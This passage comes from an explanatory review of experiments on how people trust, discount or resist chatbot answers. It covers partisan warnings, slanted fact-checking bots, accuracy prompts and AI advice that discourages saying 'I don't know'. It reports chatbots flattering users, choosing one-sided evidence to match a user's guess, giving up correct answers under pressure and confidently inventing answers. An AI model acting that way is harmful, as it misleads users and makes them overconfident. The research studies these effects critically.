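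Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the chat. Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The shorter warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and the longer one by 28%, with considerable uncertainty (9% to 35% and 16% to 40%, respectively). Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the longer warning. The warning that named no party made no detectable difference.

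Democrats and Republicans both reacted to the warnings. The estimated effect was larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Republicans who had read no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined how people resisted. People might use the warning as a shortcut and stop engaging with the chatbot's arguments, or party loyalty might make them argue back. The researchers had a language model read transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive.

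People who had read the longer warning wrote and argued more than those who had read nothing, and they showed little sign of becoming more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best. It fits inattention poorly, because people who resisted the chatbot put more effort into the conversation. That effort also left them further from the economists' view.

### Is it reasonable to discount a slanted chatbot?

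A careful reader would also question a source that leans towards the other side, so arguing back doesn't prove motivated reasoning. The size of the effect doesn't show whether the reasoning is motivated either.

Suppose Carla, a Republican, is 80% sure that tax cuts pay for themselves. She thinks a neutral chatbot would be right 80% of the time, whichever side is correct. If it argues against her view, she should be 50% sure by Bayes' rule. Then suppose she reads that the chatbot leans Democratic. She estimates that it will take the Democratic side 90% of the time when that side is right and 40% when it is wrong. For each answer, the table shows the chance that the chatbot gives it when it is true, divided by the chance that the chatbot gives it when it is false.

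| | Answer favours Democrats | Answer favours Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 4 (80 / 20) | 4 (80 / 20) |
| Chatbot that leans Democratic | 2.25 (90 / 40) | 6 (60 / 10) |

The same argument should now leave her 64% sure of her view. Her belief falls by 16 percentage points instead of 30, so the warning cuts the chatbot's persuasive effect by nearly half. Carla has no motive in this example, yet this cut is larger than the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

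The right-hand column is a better test of motive. An answer that favours Republicans deserves more weight than usual when it comes from a chatbot that leans Democratic, because it goes against the chatbot's slant. Suppose Carla also believes that rent control improves the housing supply, a view more common on the left. If a chatbot that she thinks leans left tells her she is wrong, the warning about its slant should make her more willing to believe it.

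DiGiuseppe and Robison have some data on such cases. The warnings still reduced persuasion after they accounted for whether a participant's mistaken belief matched the party's position. A general reluctance to learn from the other side predicts that a warning would reduce persuasion for a Republican who supports rent control, while reasonable discounting doesn't.

This is the best evidence in the study for motivated resistance, but it has weaknesses. The researchers grouped Republicans who worry about trade deficits with Republicans who support rent control, although worrying about trade deficits fits the views of Trump's party. Participants may also not have known which party favours which position. And some may have taken the warning to mean that ChatGPT was unreliable in general, which would have given them a reason to discount everything it told them. The warning that named no party had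 no effect, which counts against this last explanation, but that warning was also milder.

Other results fit motivated reasoning less well. If people were protecting their party, the warnings should have had the most effect on strong partisans and on people who most disliked the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference for either group. Prior trust in AI and knowledge of the topic made no significant difference either. Tests like these need large samples, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

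The way chatbots behave may also justify some discounting. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people evaluated leading models' answers to questions from Reddit users. On average, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. But the lean varied by issue, and on a few issues most models leaned conservative. An answer that liberals like better may also simply be correct, since approval doesn't measure accuracy.

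Models can favor one party much more strongly when a prompt forces them to choose. Dmytro Sizov (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, a news story in Ukrainian, describes a test in which researchers required models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The researchers used the developer version of each model, because the consumer apps declined to answer. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default.

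A user who knows about such tests has reason to be cautious when asking a chatbot whom to vote for. The tests give less reason to doubt a chatbot's account of what most economists think about rent control. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants also read opposite warnings about the same model. Every fact in the warnings was true, but ChatGPT can't lean towards both parties overall. Many participants may have responded sensibly to what they read and still ended up too sceptical.

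### Fact-checkers with a political slant

Participants in the ChatGPT experiment read about a slant but talked to a model with no instructions to favour either party. For the headline experiments where wrong verdicts changed people's trust, He and colleagues built two bots that were actually slanted. Both ran on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to express left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing equivalent. Participants saw examples of the outlets each bot used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot.

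In the first experiment, 412 people used one bot for four headlines and the other bot for the remaining four. They also rated their own politics and each bot's on a seven-point scale, so that He and colleagues could measure how far people thought each bot's politics were from their own.

Both bots changed participants' trust in headlines, whichever side the participants were on. When a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust rose slightly more if the bot was on the participant's side, but He and colleagues call the difference negligible. A bot's politics made a clearer difference only when it correctly confirmed a headline politically distant from the reader. For example, a liberal reading a true headline that favoured conservatives gained less trust in it if she saw the confirming bot as very conservative than if she saw it as fairly moderate.

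This pattern fits the table about Carla. A liberal would expect a conservative bot to confirm good news for conservatives, so its confirmation is weak evidence. For headlines close to the reader's own politics, the regression estimates suggest the opposite effect, with confirmation from a distant bot raising trust slightly more, but direct comparisons found no significant difference. He and colleagues also found no effect of the bot's politics on trust in false headlines, although by the logic of the table, a liberal should have discounted a conservative bot that debunked a story favourable to liberals.

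A bot's politics may have mattered little because its answers contained evidence people could judge for themselves. The bots had to cite at least three sources, including fact-checkers such as Snopes or Reuters where possible. A liberal could distrust the right-wing bot and still accept what Reuters had reported. Openly partisan fact-checkers can also correct false beliefs, according to *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025).

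In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) showed 682 Americans a false partisan story, then an AI's verdict that cited a source from the participant's own side, the other side, or a third party. Citing a source from the participant's own side made the correction more effective when the story favoured that side. An example would be a chatbot citing Fox News to a Republican to debunk a story that flatters Republicans.

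Reasoned trust can explain this result, because a source that contradicts its own side's story has little reason to be unfair. Motivated reasoning can explain it too, since people may find it easier to give up a false story when an ally corrects it. Either way, a chatbot might persuade more sceptics by citing sources from their own side than by appearing politically neutral, though the same technique would make a wrong verdict more convincing.

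### When people choose the bot

In their second experiment, He and colleagues let 293 people choose which bot to use for all eight headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-wing bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-wing one. Political loyalty can't explain the moderates' choice. They may have thought the left-wing bot's news outlets were more reliable, and the more than a third of conservatives who chose it may have had the same reason.

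People who picked the right-wing bot got slightly less accurate answers. Across the two experiments, it correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-wing bot. For false headlines, the figures were 85% to 91% for the right-wing bot and 90% to 91% for the left-wing bot. Participants could not have known these figures when they chose.

Being able to choose a chatbot could also increase uncritical acceptance by letting people avoid unwelcome answers. Someone who always asks a chatbot that seems to be on their side may never learn that another would have disagreed. This risk was limited in He and colleagues' experiment because both bots usually gave the correct verdict. On X, Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on about one post in seven, so people who asked only one of them would miss more disagreement.

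### Wrong answers from a friendly chatbot

Most of this evidence concerns people who resist correct answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for the economists' consensus, and most of the fact-checks in the other experiments were right. Uncritical acceptance is most dangerous when a chatbot that seems to be on the user's side gives a wrong answer that the user likes, and resistance to a hostile chatbot doesn't show how people behave in that case.

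DiGiuseppe and Robison could have tested this by telling some participants that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party, but none of their four groups read such a message. Their chatbot also never defended a mistaken belief.

Testing people with a chatbot that seems to share their politics could also help separate motivated reasoning from reasonable trust. If Carla believes that a chatbot leans Republican, an answer that favours Republicans should be weaker evidence to her than the same answer from a neutral chatbot, because she would expect it whether or not it was true. A motivated user would accept it more readily. However, Carla may think that Republicans are usually right and so expect a Republican chatbot to be more accurate. Researchers would therefore need to ask participants in advance how often they expect the chatbot to be right about each side's claims.

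He and colleagues come closest to testing the dangerous case, in which a bot from the participant's own side endorses a false headline that favours that side. Their bots sometimes called false headlines true, but this combination was rare. The first experiment included 1,648 judgments of false headlines, and in at most about 15% of them the bot did not call the headline false. If a quarter of those involved both a bot and a headline from the participant's side, that leaves at most around 60 cases, and in some of them the bot's verdict was "unverifiable" rather than true. The paper does not report these cases separately.

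A rough comparison of the two experiments gives no sign that people accept errors more readily from a bot on their own side. Everyone in the first experiment used both bots, while most people in the second used one from their own side, so if side mattered, wrong verdicts should have moved people more in the second. But wrong endorsements of false headlines raised trust less in the second experiment, and wrong rejections of true ones lowered it by about the same amount in both. Because there were so few errors and each experiment had different participants, this comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

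People also accept slanted answers from chatbots that are not on their side. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a biased model before giving their opinions or dividing up a budget. They moved towards the model's bias regardless of their own party. This suggests that a chatbot can lead people astray even when it doesn't share their politics, although a slant is not the same as a factual error.

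Acceptance was already high in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. If people are nearly as trusting on political questions, a friendly reputation can't raise the follow rate much, but a hostile one can lower it a lot. People may be less trusting on political questions, because they often have views of their own to set against the answer, and that would leave more room for a friendly reputation to raise the rate. To measure the effect of reputation, researchers would need to give people the same wrong answers from chatbots they consider friendly, neutral and hostile, and compare the follow rates for answers that favour each side.

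## Chatbots that tailor answers to the user's view

A false headline is the same for every reader, though a Democrat and a Republican may judge it differently. A chatbot writes its answer after the user asks a question, so it can produce one that fits the user's view on request. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with or argue for the views they express.

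Chatbots can tailor answers to users' politics even when users don't state them. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with different political outlooks and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines without naming their ideology. The chatbots recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. In 60% to 90% of conversations, they moved towards the user's initial view, especially with extreme users. Penn State researchers also found that models mirrored a user's politics more when they could accurately infer them from the conversation.

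### From a leading question to a firmer belief

Tailoring often starts with the wording of the question. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that someone who asks whether films are getting longer is likely to get an affirming reply, and so is someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Search engines have a milder form of this problem. People who search for "caffeine health risks" find pages about risks and rarely notice that their query narrowed the results. But a chatbot can write a new case for whatever the user suggested, while a search engine can only select from existing pages.

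Chatbots can also tailor which arguments they raise. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent a chatbot two opening messages about each of 30 decisions, one for each way the user might be leaning. The chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for an option when the user already leaned towards it. These arguments may all be true, but the reply is slanted by what it leaves out, which is hard for the user to notice.

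In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, sided with the user's stated view on 72% to 80% of contested questions, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the model's final answer was right 59.6% of the time without special instructions and 81.9% of the time with instructions to put accuracy before agreement. So a user who objects to a correct but unwelcome answer may well get a wrong one that she likes better.

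In the last step, the user treats the reply as independent support for her view, although it partly reflects how she asked. She becomes more confident and assumes more in her next question.

### A rationalisation without a motive

In Kunda's account, motivated reasoners search their own memories for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. A sycophantic chatbot can do this one-sided search for a user who only wants to know the truth. She then ends up with the same kind of one-sided evidence as a motivated reasoner, even though she didn't want any particular answer.

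Batista and Griffiths prove that this can happen even to a perfectly rational user. They compare two chatbots. The first draws each piece of evidence *d* from the world as it is, or *p*(*d* | truth). The second draws it from the world as it would be if the hypothesis the user has just named, *h*\*, were true, or *p*(*d* | *h*\*). A user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule will approach the truth with the first chatbot. With the second, if she thinks the evidence is drawn from the world as it is, she will grow more certain of *h*\* whether or not it is true.

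Suppose 100 people think explanations A and B are equally likely. Half ask a chatbot about A and half about B. A is correct, and each piece of evidence has an 80% chance of favouring the correct explanation. An honest chatbot gives 80 people evidence for A, which makes them 80% sure of A, and 20 people evidence for B, which leaves them 20% sure of A. The average belief in A rises from 50% to 68%.

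A sycophantic chatbot chooses evidence as if each person were right. Of the 50 who asked about A, 40 get evidence for A, and so do 10 of the 50 who asked about B. That leaves 50 people 80% sure of A and 50 people 80% sure of B. The average belief in A is still 50%, so the group has learned nothing, but everyone is more confident. Someone who asks about the same explanation ten times will typically get eight pieces of evidence for it and two against, which would make her 99.98% sure of it. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a similar model, in which an ideally rational user proposes a bolder version of an idea each time the chatbot approves the last one.

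Motives can still matter. Someone who hopes for a certain answer may word the question to get it, or stop asking once they have it. The proof also depends on the user not knowing that the evidence is slanted, and later experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

A model may misread evidence in a partisan way as well as select it that way. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) told eight models to adopt personas, some of them political. The models then did two tasks from research on people, judging headlines and interpreting numerical evidence, including evidence on gun control like that in Kahan's experiment. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret the gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. Personas also reduced discernment by up to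 9%, and prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

These are the largest effects Dash and colleagues found, and telling a model to play a partisan is a much stronger prompt than a hint in a user's question. The models may simply have imitated how partisans write. But if a chatbot does take on its user's outlook, it could give her a biased reading of a table she would have read correctly herself.

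### A number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess that the numbers must go up by two. In this version, the rule was only that all three numbers had to be even. An AI running on GPT-5.1 showed participants new sequences over three rounds. In each round, participants stated their best guess at the rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

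| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, where the AI had instructions to make participants feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% found the rule.

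The AI with no instructions about which sequences to choose had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Sequences that fitted the guess also obeyed the true rule, so an AI could make people more confident in a wrong guess without giving them any false examples. Thinking harder about the examples wouldn't help much unless it led participants to ask for ones that might break the rule.

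Everyone in the experiment used an AI, so the results don't show that people would have done better alone. Wason's original participants, who proposed their own sequences, also mostly chose ones that fitted their guesses. People in the random group were the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1% did, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the AI confirmed), which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable. But the gaps between the groups are large, and they show how much worse a user can do when a chatbot's examples follow her guess.

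### Politics and personal quarrels

The puzzle had no political or personal stakes. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political issues: gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and others to one that questioned those views (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). A control group talked to an AI about owning cats and dogs. Because this group got no help with the political question, it is close to a comparison with no AI.

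*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. A disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

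GPT-4o without special instructions did not make people's attitudes significantly more extreme, contrary to what Rathje and colleagues expected. Their third experiment separated facts from validation. Sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on extremity only when they provided facts. Validation made the chat more enjoyable, but one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, as Batista and Griffiths's theory would predict.

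The largest effects come from personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

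In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.04-point difference could therefore come from flattery making people more self-righteous, from disapproval making them more contrite, or from both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also did not establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

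A later experiment by an overlapping team suggests that disapproval caused much of the earlier effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures.

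Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with an AI several times a week. People who had a sycophantic AI were no more certain of their views than those who had a neutral one, and did not rate themselves significantly further above average. But they were more inclined to act on the AI's advice and slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had chosen topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so following the AI more readily could harm users even if they became no more certain of their views.

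### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. In March 2026 they gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of them with real money at stake. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split savings between a safe account and an investment fund, or what tax a fictional person owed. They read about each decision and indicated which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chose at once, and for others they first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

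The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions designed to imitate products like ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. In each of the 30 tasks, it flattered participants more than it criticised them on average. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's side, though about three quarters did so less strongly than the experiment's chatbot.

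Talking to the chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Without a chatbot, the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the conversation closed about a fifth of the gap, with each side moving by roughly the same amount. If sycophancy drives people further in the direction they already lean, the gap should have widened. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only task with even weak evidence of divergence was putting a price on two bags of coffee (p = 0.054). The pattern was similar for moral decisions, financial decisions and problems with a correct answer.

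Part of the convergence may be an artefact, because three tasks offered only two options, and anything that makes people choose more erratically on such a task will bring the two sides together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty about those three choices instead of the choices, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations in otherwise similar analyses.

Convergence in participants' choices isn't always an improvement, because most of the decisions had no correct answer and people who want different things have no reason to choose alike. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants became more confident on both kinds of task.

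In some conversations, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of its arguments that supported their leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and the convergence between the two sides shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The added sycophancy therefore cancelled most of the effect of talking to the chatbot, but it didn't leave the two sides further apart than no conversation at all.

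Few experts expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked what a sycophantic chatbot would do. Most (82%) predicted that it would push people's views apart, and only 10% expected as much convergence as the experiment found. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have led some experts to give it too much weight.

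### Do users discount flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to take their side and that they adjust for this. Batista and Griffiths instead assume in their proof that users mistake slanted evidence for ordinary evidence.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose the correct answer to a question is yes. Eva is 60% sure of yes, and Dan is 60% sure of no. They consult a chatbot that agrees with 95% of users who are right and 70% of users who are wrong. A user who knows this learns little when it agrees with her and a lot when it doesn't. Another user might believe that the chatbot is neutral and right 80% of the time, and take its answer at face value. By Bayes' rule, people like Eva and Dan would on average believe in yes to the following extent:

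| | Eva | Dan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| After, allowing for flattery | 65% | 47% | 18 points |
| After, taking the answer at face value | 83% | 32% | 51 points |

The chatbot usually agrees with both users. Their views still move closer together if they take its flattery into account, but the gap between them more than doubles if they don't.

Two of Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit this account. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which makes sense if experience teaches users how much flattery to expect. Extra sycophancy weakened the convergence, as expected if participants had allowed only for the usual amount. On this reading, most users' trust in chatbots is reasoned and fairly well judged.

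What people say about sycophantic chatbots is harder to reconcile with the idea that they discount flattering advice. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants called the flattering AI "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people whose AI had disapproved of them. Someone who thinks an adviser is unbiased has no reason to discount its advice. People may correct for ordinary flattery without being aware of it, and Rathje and colleagues' chatbots, which were instructed to validate people's views, may have flattered more than participants expected. But this is hard to apply to Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic AI, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, or to the number puzzle, where a standard GPT-5.1 made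 people more confident in guesses that were mostly wrong. Perhaps they didn't think to discount its sequences because a row of numbers doesn't look like flattery.

The account also predicts that opposing arguments should often carry extra weight, because a flatterer would leave them out. In Conlon and Schwardmann's transcripts, supporting and opposing arguments had about equal influence. That would make sense if users mentally subtract a fixed amount of support from every conversation, but it doesn't suggest that they give a chatbot's objections extra weight.

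A simpler explanation for the convergence is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't thought of. They had first seen each problem only minutes earlier, and 38% of the chatbot's arguments went against their leaning. Views converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. People discussing abortion or gun control have usually heard the main arguments already, so a sycophantic chatbot has less new information to offer and can mostly just add support for their side. This could explain why Rathje and colleagues found that extra sycophancy made views more extreme than in the control group, while Conlon and Schwardmann found no such divergence. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to people's identity.

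Discounting could add to this effect, but nobody has measured it directly. Researchers could ask users to predict what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite leaning. If the account is right, users who predict this well should be the hardest to mislead.

### Do users want agreement?

If people prefer sycophantic chatbots, companies have a reason to supply them, and training on user ratings can also make a model more likely to agree with users. The studies' findings on what people prefer seem to conflict, largely because the studies gave participants different alternatives.

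Rathje and colleagues' participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose them more often. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people rated the sycophantic AI 9% higher in quality than the disapproving one and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other AIs to say that it gave the most useful advice.

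When Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with an even more sycophantic one, participants no longer preferred the more sycophantic one. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although that difference could be due to chance.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, one had no special instructions, one had instructions to be mildly sycophantic, and one had instructions to be strongly sycophantic. People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any other. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the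 version without special instructions. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the version without special instructions.

People therefore seem to like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already give them. Companies thus have little reason to add more, but they may lose some goodwill if they make a chatbot less agreeable. How much they lose depends partly on what users disliked about the accuracy-first version. Users came away less confident from 13.9% of their discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version, and people may resent that. They may also have disliked its tone, which Naveed and Fain did not vary separately from its readiness to disagree.

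Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on test questions and satisfaction in discussions of opinion, so their participants never saw the agreeable chatbot get a fact wrong and the blunt one get it right. They therefore didn't have to choose between agreement and accuracy. Park and colleagues found that some people choose an adviser who contradicts them about everyday dilemmas. More people might do so if they could see how much accuracy they were losing by choosing agreement.

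## Accuracy reminders, money and feedback

Reminding users to ask whether an answer is true might make them less willing to settle for an agreeable one. MIT's business school, where Rand worked, made a similar argument about false news in *When it comes to spotting fake news* (2018), its announcement of *Lazy, not biased*. Simple nudges that bring accuracy to mind could help if people believe fake news because they are lazy, but if the cause is partisan bias, they would have to become less partisan, which is much harder to achieve.

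### The accuracy prompt

An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to think about whether something is true. In the most common version, people see one headline on a neutral subject and answer yes or no to the question "To the best of your knowledge, is the above headline accurate?" Then they see other headlines and rate how likely they would be to share each one.

The prompt gives no information about those other headlines. It can help only people who would rather share true stories and can partly recognise them, but are thinking about something else, such as what will amuse their friends. As *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* points out, some people knowingly share false stories, for example to provoke others, and the prompt should have no effect on them.

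In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported that asking a single question of this kind nearly tripled the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines about COVID-19. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the experiment with newer headlines and found no detectable effect among the first 701 participants. They then recruited more people, as they had planned to do in that case, and with 1,583 participants found an effect about half as large as the original. This is weak evidence, because they tested the data twice without correcting for it. In one of their analyses, the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the question had an effect as if it had none.

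Pennycook and Rand later pooled 20 experiments by their own group, with 26,863 American participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, the prompts lowered average willingness to share false headlines from 34 to 31 and left it at about 40 for true ones. Discernment, the gap between the two, grew by about 72%. The percentage is large because the gap was only about five points to begin with.

The prompts reduced sharing most for headlines that looked implausible. They worked better for people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), and had no detectable effect on people who failed most of the survey's attention checks, who may not have read the prompts.

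Researchers also disagreed about whether prompts work for conservatives. If conservatives shared false stories to help their side, a reminder should do little to stop them. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, a joint paper by the rival teams, reports 70 analyses of 21 experiments with 27,828 people. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, but the size of the effect differed significantly with politics in half of them. For instance, single-headline prompts helped Democrats more. The difference could come from motive, or from Republicans having more trouble recognising the false headlines, which a reminder can't fix.

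Prompts seem to have a small effect outside experiments too. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues showed Twitter users three accuracy ads a day for more than a week. Among active users who had shared misinformation before, the probability of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7% to 6.3%.

### Reminders about chatbot answers

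There is less reason to expect accuracy reminders to work on chatbot answers than on headlines. People often share a headline without caring much whether it is true, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually already wants the right answer. A reminder could still help users who have forgotten that chatbots make mistakes. But reminders work best on claims that look false, and a chatbot's wrong answers often don't look false.

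No published experiment seems to have given people a standard accuracy prompt and then compared how often they followed a chatbot's right and wrong answers. The closest studies tested warnings, which remind people to think but also give them information about the chatbot.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that uses a second AI to review each chatbot reply. When it detects a problem such as overconfidence, flattery or possibly made-up information, it puts a small label under the reply, which users can click for an explanation. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but this didn't necessarily lead to a detectable change in their behaviour. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest change.

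General warnings may lower trust without showing people what to doubt. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people considered using chatbots for health questions. Messages about risks, especially health risks, reduced their trust but did not make them more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew little about AI tended to lose the most trust, without a matching gain in that confidence. Because confidence isn't the same as skill, the results don't show whether the messages improved people's decisions.

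A warning can also fail when the adviser argues for a wrong answer. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the instructions told everyone that their adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. In one experiment, an AI that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row still persuaded 89% of participants on the fifth question. Because everyone read the same warning, there was no unwarned group for comparison. The warning may have helped, but participants clearly still made many errors. Skitka's students also made errors despite seeing the word "Verify" on their screens.

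### Six questions about films

Most experiments on payment and chatbots require an answer, so they can't show whether people would rather admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They picked details that people rarely write about online, so a language model would likely invent an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly.

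In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions, and some of them could ask the AI for advice. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, counting blanks and nonsense as well as "I don't know", compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment in Study 1b with 310 people, using wrong answers they had saved in advance. In that study, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI.

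Participants in these two studies lost nothing by declining to answer, but they also lost nothing by guessing wrong. In Studies 2 to 4, with about 800 people each, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They were told this once at the start of Study 2, and reminded before every question in Study 3. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared next to each question whether or not the participant wanted it.

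| | No AI | No AI, money at stake | AI | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 2: correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3: declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 3: correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4: declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4: correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

People who had the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up a correct answer for a wrong one.

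People with AI were also much more confident. Study 2 asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, the average was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without it. With money at stake, the averages were 73.5 and 37.7. Having to rate their confidence may have encouraged people to guess, which could be why so few declined to answer in that study.

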